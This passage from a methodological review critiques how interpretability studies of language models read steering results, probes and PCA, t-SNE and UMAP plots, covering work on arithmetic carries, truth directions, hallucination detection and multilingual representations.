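In the steering test, Wen and colleagues took the direction from the average activation for "4 with carry 1" to the average for "5 with carry 2", multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$, and added it to four final-layer activations. A 5 that should have been a 4 flipped at about $\alpha=-0.1$, whereas a correct 5 flipped at −0.5. A 4 that should have been a 5 flipped at 0.3, and a correct 4 at 0.5. They conclude that a carry-like direction controls the model's choice.

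However, this direction changes the digit and the carry together, and the researchers applied it just before the model picks a digit. Let $v$ be the steering direction and $D$ the amount by which 5 beats 4. Then

$$D(\alpha)=D(0)+\alpha\,(w_5-w_4)^{\top}v,\qquad\text{so the output flips at}\qquad \alpha^{*}=-\frac{D(0)}{(w_5-w_4)^{\top}v}.$$

The model normalises the activation first, but this only applies fixed weights, which we can include in $w_4$ and $w_5$, and a positive scaling factor, which can't change the sign of $D$. The denominator is the same for every activation, so the order of the four thresholds reflects only the initial gap between the two digits' scores. The test confirms that these scores were close in the two errors, but it would give the same result if the final layer contained no separate carry signal.

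A more revealing test would add the same vector to an activation that would otherwise produce a 7. If the vector represents "one more carry", the output should become 8. If it represents "5 and not 4", there is no reason to expect an 8.

A correction experiment separates the raw sum from the carry better. Combining a probe's reading of the raw sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true raw sum and a probe's reading of the carry. The carry is evidently the less reliable signal, at least as far as these probes can read the two.

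### Broken threads in Aligned UMAP

Wen and colleagues also plotted every layer with Aligned UMAP, a version of UMAP that penalizes large movements of points between successive plots. From layer 1 to layer 23, the activations formed ten large groups, which matched the digit the model had just written, and each contained ten smaller groups. At layer 24 these groups collapsed into an ellipse, which later separated into threads. The probes' accuracy on the raw sum and the next digit was close to chance before layer 24 and jumped at that layer, which supports a real change there.

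In the last panel, the threads were disconnected, although ordinary UMAP had shown them as continuous. The researchers attribute the breaks to Aligned UMAP, saying that the separate clusters in early layers constrain the positions of points in later ones. That is plausible, but the two versions of UMAP give different results for continuity, which is the property the theory depends on.

The researchers made a similar judgement when the model added four numbers. Some threads crossed on the two-dimensional plot, but they treated the crossings as a projection artefact because these disappeared in a three-dimensional UMAP plot. In both cases, they treated the features that fit their theory as real and the others as distortion. A split-sample test on pairs of neighbouring groups could determine which features are real.

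### True and false statements on PCA plots

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) contains an early and influential example of visible structure in PCA plots of language model activations. Marks and Tegmark collected simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded activations from LLaMA-2 models, mostly at the full stop. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true statements separated from false ones along the first two principal components.

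PCA did not use the truth labels, so the separation in these plots is much better evidence than separation along a direction fitted to those labels. However, the researchers designed each dataset to vary in little except truth, so the plots don't show that truth accounts for much of the variance in activations on ordinary text. When the activations came from the last word instead of the full stop, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that true and false statements ending in "China" appeared together.

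The direction that separated true from false statements often differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they were the same. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions in the 13-billion-parameter model went from opposite in earlier layers to nearly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

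Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain a second feature, such as how closely two words are associated. "Paris is in France" is true and links two associated words, while "Paris is not in France" is false but links the same two. Let $t$ and $u$ be unit vectors at right angles for truth and association, with strengths $a$ and $b$. True and false statements then differ along $at+bu$ in the original dataset and along $at-bu$ in the negated one. The cosine between these two directions is

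$$\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2} .$$

The cosine between the two directions is −0.6 if association is twice as strong as truth, 0 if they are equally strong and 0.6 if truth is twice as strong. If truth gradually became stronger than association, the directions would go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, as observed. The two features would be impossible to tell apart on a plot of the original city statements alone.

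The probability of the text raises the same difficulty. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. A direction that tracked only probability would separate true from false city statements quite well, but would mostly reverse the two for the negations.

The researchers therefore tested probes on datasets they had not been trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. This is good evidence that the models represent something closer to truth than to probability, although they could instead represent what is commonly believed. The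 researchers subtracted each dataset's mean before testing, so the results show that the datasets share a direction but don't establish a shared threshold.

Steering was less specific. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations and measured how far this moved the model from treating a false statement as false (0) to treating it as true (1). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from the city statements scored 0.77, but the one from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. The test statements were about translations, where truth and probability correlated at 0.95, so this experiment could hardly distinguish the two.

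The steering results also show that a hyperplane that separates two classes may not give the direction the model uses. With training data that included negations, steering along the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and steering along a logistic regression probe's direction scored only 0.33, although both classified the translation statements about equally well.

### A t-SNE plot as confirmation of a probe

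Later work on detecting false answers often pairs probes with t-SNE plots. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four datasets of 400 items each. Each item was a question or prompt with a supplied correct or incorrect answer, and the activation came from the answer's last token. At the best layer, linear probes had an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000.

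Aiersilan reports that correct and incorrect answers formed distinct clusters in t-SNE plots of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B activations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The paper argues that the Qwen plot confirms that the separation is genuine, "not an artifact of the linear classifier".

The probe's own scores suggest that the classes overlap considerably. If two equally large classes follow bell curves of the same width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, then

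$$\text{AUROC}=F\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{best accuracy}=F\!\left(\frac d2\right),$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Llama's AUROC of 0.914 corresponds to a distance of 1.93, which predicts an accuracy of 83.3%. The measured accuracy was 82.5%. A distance of 1.93 is also just too small for two peaks, so even the direction that separates the answers best would probably show a single hump.

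The t-SNE plot could still show two groups, because t-SNE uses all the coordinates and tends to exaggerate gaps. But the plot can't confirm linear separability, and it isn't needed to rule out memorisation by the probe, since the held-out answers already test that. There were only 80 held-out answers, though, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, and reporting the best of about 30 layers makes the result look a little better than it is.

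Aiersilan also measured class separation without a trained classifier, by dividing the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes. The paper presents this ratio as support for the probes because, on TruthfulQA, it levelled off around the layers where the probes did best. But in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio was highest at block 0, before any layer had processed the text, and the classes overlapped heavily on the plots there. A token's vector at block 0 reflects only which token it is, so any difference between the classes there must come from which tokens the answers end with. The paper acknowledges this, but the measure still contradicts the probes about as often as it supports them.

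Two of the near-perfect scores may also have trivial explanations. Aiersilan built the synthetic dataset from 78 facts, with one true and one false statement for each, but the dataset contains 200 true statements. Unless the wording varied, most true statements in the test set probably had exact copies in the training set. On HaluEval, where the probes reached 0.998, the first layer's attention entropy alone reached an AUROC of up to 0.941. Attention entropy measures how widely a token's attention is spread, and it can be higher in longer texts, so comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers would be a sensible check.

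### Languages that mix in the middle layers

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B the same reasoning problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and plotted the last-token activations from every layer with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. The activations clustered by language near the input and output but mixed in the layers between. Based on this mixing, they suggest that the middle layers leave the surface form of language behind and encode more universal meaning.

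Languages can mix on a plot even when the activations contain a clear language signal. If content varies a lot and language adds only a small shift, translations of the same problem will be neighbours, even though a probe could identify the language almost perfectly. In the multilingual study described earlier, probes could identify the language at every layer, even where nearly all the language information lay in low-variance components. That study used other models, but the same could easily be true of these two.

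Shao and colleagues also compared activations in the full space. On one dataset, the cosine similarity between the Chinese and English versions of the same problem rose from 0.58 at the first layer of Llama-3-8B to a peak of 0.85, then fell to 0.36 at the last. The similarity between different problems in the same language fell and then rose again. These measurements are better evidence than the plots are that content matters more, relative to language, in the middle of the model.

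The missing comparison is between different problems in *different* languages. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 0.85 comes from shared meaning and how much from an offset common to all activations. A simple alternative would be to check how many of each problem's four nearest neighbours are its four translations. If nearly all of them are, the model must represent the shared content strongly. A language probe on the same activations would then show whether they also encode the language.

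### A language direction among 150 components

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for a direction that separates two languages. At each layer, Srivastav computed 150 principal components from sentences in both languages and kept the one along which the languages differed most, relative to their spread.

The difference is unlikely to be a chance result of choosing the best of 150 components. With 20,000 sentences in each language, the largest chance difference would typically be about 0.03 standard deviations. Punctuation is a more realistic concern, because the activations came from the last token of each sentence and Chinese uses a different full stop from English. The English–Spanish comparison doesn't have this problem, because both languages use the same full stop.

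Steering worked in all seven models. With the direction added at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B, 99.4% of the characters in the model's replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. This control matters because adding random directions also shifted some larger Qwen models towards English. Removing the direction in the early and middle layers had little effect on Chinese replies, which suggests that other directions also encode the language or that later layers restore it.

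The chosen component could be any of the 150, so a direction can control the output language without appearing on a plot of the first two components. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but comparing them properly requires checking which layers each covers.

| Study and model | Layers | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, middle stage of Llama-3-8B | 2–29 of 32 | 6–91% |
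| Shao and colleagues, middle stage of Qwen2-7B | 3–25 of 28 | 11–89% |
| Srivastav, Qwen3.5-2B, English to Chinese | 17–23 of 24 | 71–96% |
| Srivastav, Qwen3.5-2B, English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 of 24 | 21–29% and 71–88% |
| Srivastav, Qwen3.5-2B, Spanish to English | 12–17 of 24 | 50–71% |

Most of the layers where steering worked well are in the middle stage, which Shao and colleagues assign to language-independent reasoning. But that stage covers most of the network, and they don't specify which layers looked mixed on the plots. In Llama-3-8B, the Chinese–English similarity fell from 0.80 at layer 24 to 0.63 at layer 29, so the two languages were separating well before the end of the stage.

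The two studies also used different models, and Srivastav found that the best layers for steering varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. Together, the studies suggest that information about language remains available and usable in at least some middle layers. Someone would have to run both analyses on the same model to show whether this is true of the layers where the plots look mixed.

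### Overlap and continuous organisation

It is risky to treat overlap on a PCA plot, as researchers sometimes do, as evidence that a model represents something as a continuum rather than as separate categories. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) provide data that show why. They wrote 653 groups of prompts about ambiguous personal difficulties. Each group had six versions of the same underlying concern, framed differently, such as a formal record or a request to an adviser. They then labelled each model reply by how much it assumed about the user's situation.

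Linear probes predicted a two-way version of this label with a balanced accuracy of about 0.72 to 0.83 on a framing they hadn't been trained on. If the two classes formed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about 1.2 to 1.9 standard deviations apart, so the classes would overlap even along the direction that best separates them. They would overlap at least as much on a typical PCA plot, whether the model had two noisy categories or a smooth scale. Errors in the labels would make the classes appear to overlap even more.

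A better test for a continuum would train a probe on only the two extremes of the study's original four labels, which run from disengaged replies to strongly interpretive ones. If the probe placed the two middle categories in order between the extremes, a graded representation would be more plausible. Bedoui and colleagues caution that their labels need not correspond to discrete internal states.

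The source of the probe's signal is also uncertain. The activations came from the last token of each reply, so the model had already processed the whole reply that the label describes. The word-based baseline, which also did well, used only the prompt. A word-based baseline with access to the reply would show whether the probe detects anything beyond the reply's wording.

### Attention and MLP outputs

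In GPT-2 and LLaMa models, attention layers and MLP layers take turns adding their outputs to each token's vector. The outputs of the two layer types form separate groups on both PCA and UMAP plots. The PCA result matters more than the agreement between the methods, because any gap between groups on a PCA plot also exists in the full space.

Very long first-token vectors can dominate the PCA plots. Scaling every vector to length 1 prevents this. The two groups remain separate after scaling, so they differ in direction and not only in length.

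The separation may still come only from a constant difference between the average outputs of attention and MLP layers, which is enough to produce two groups. The layers use different weights, so their averages are unlikely to be the same. Subtracting each component's average before plotting would test this. If the groups then merged, the original plot would have shown little more than the difference in averages. Repeating the plot with a randomly initialised model would show whether the separation depends on training.
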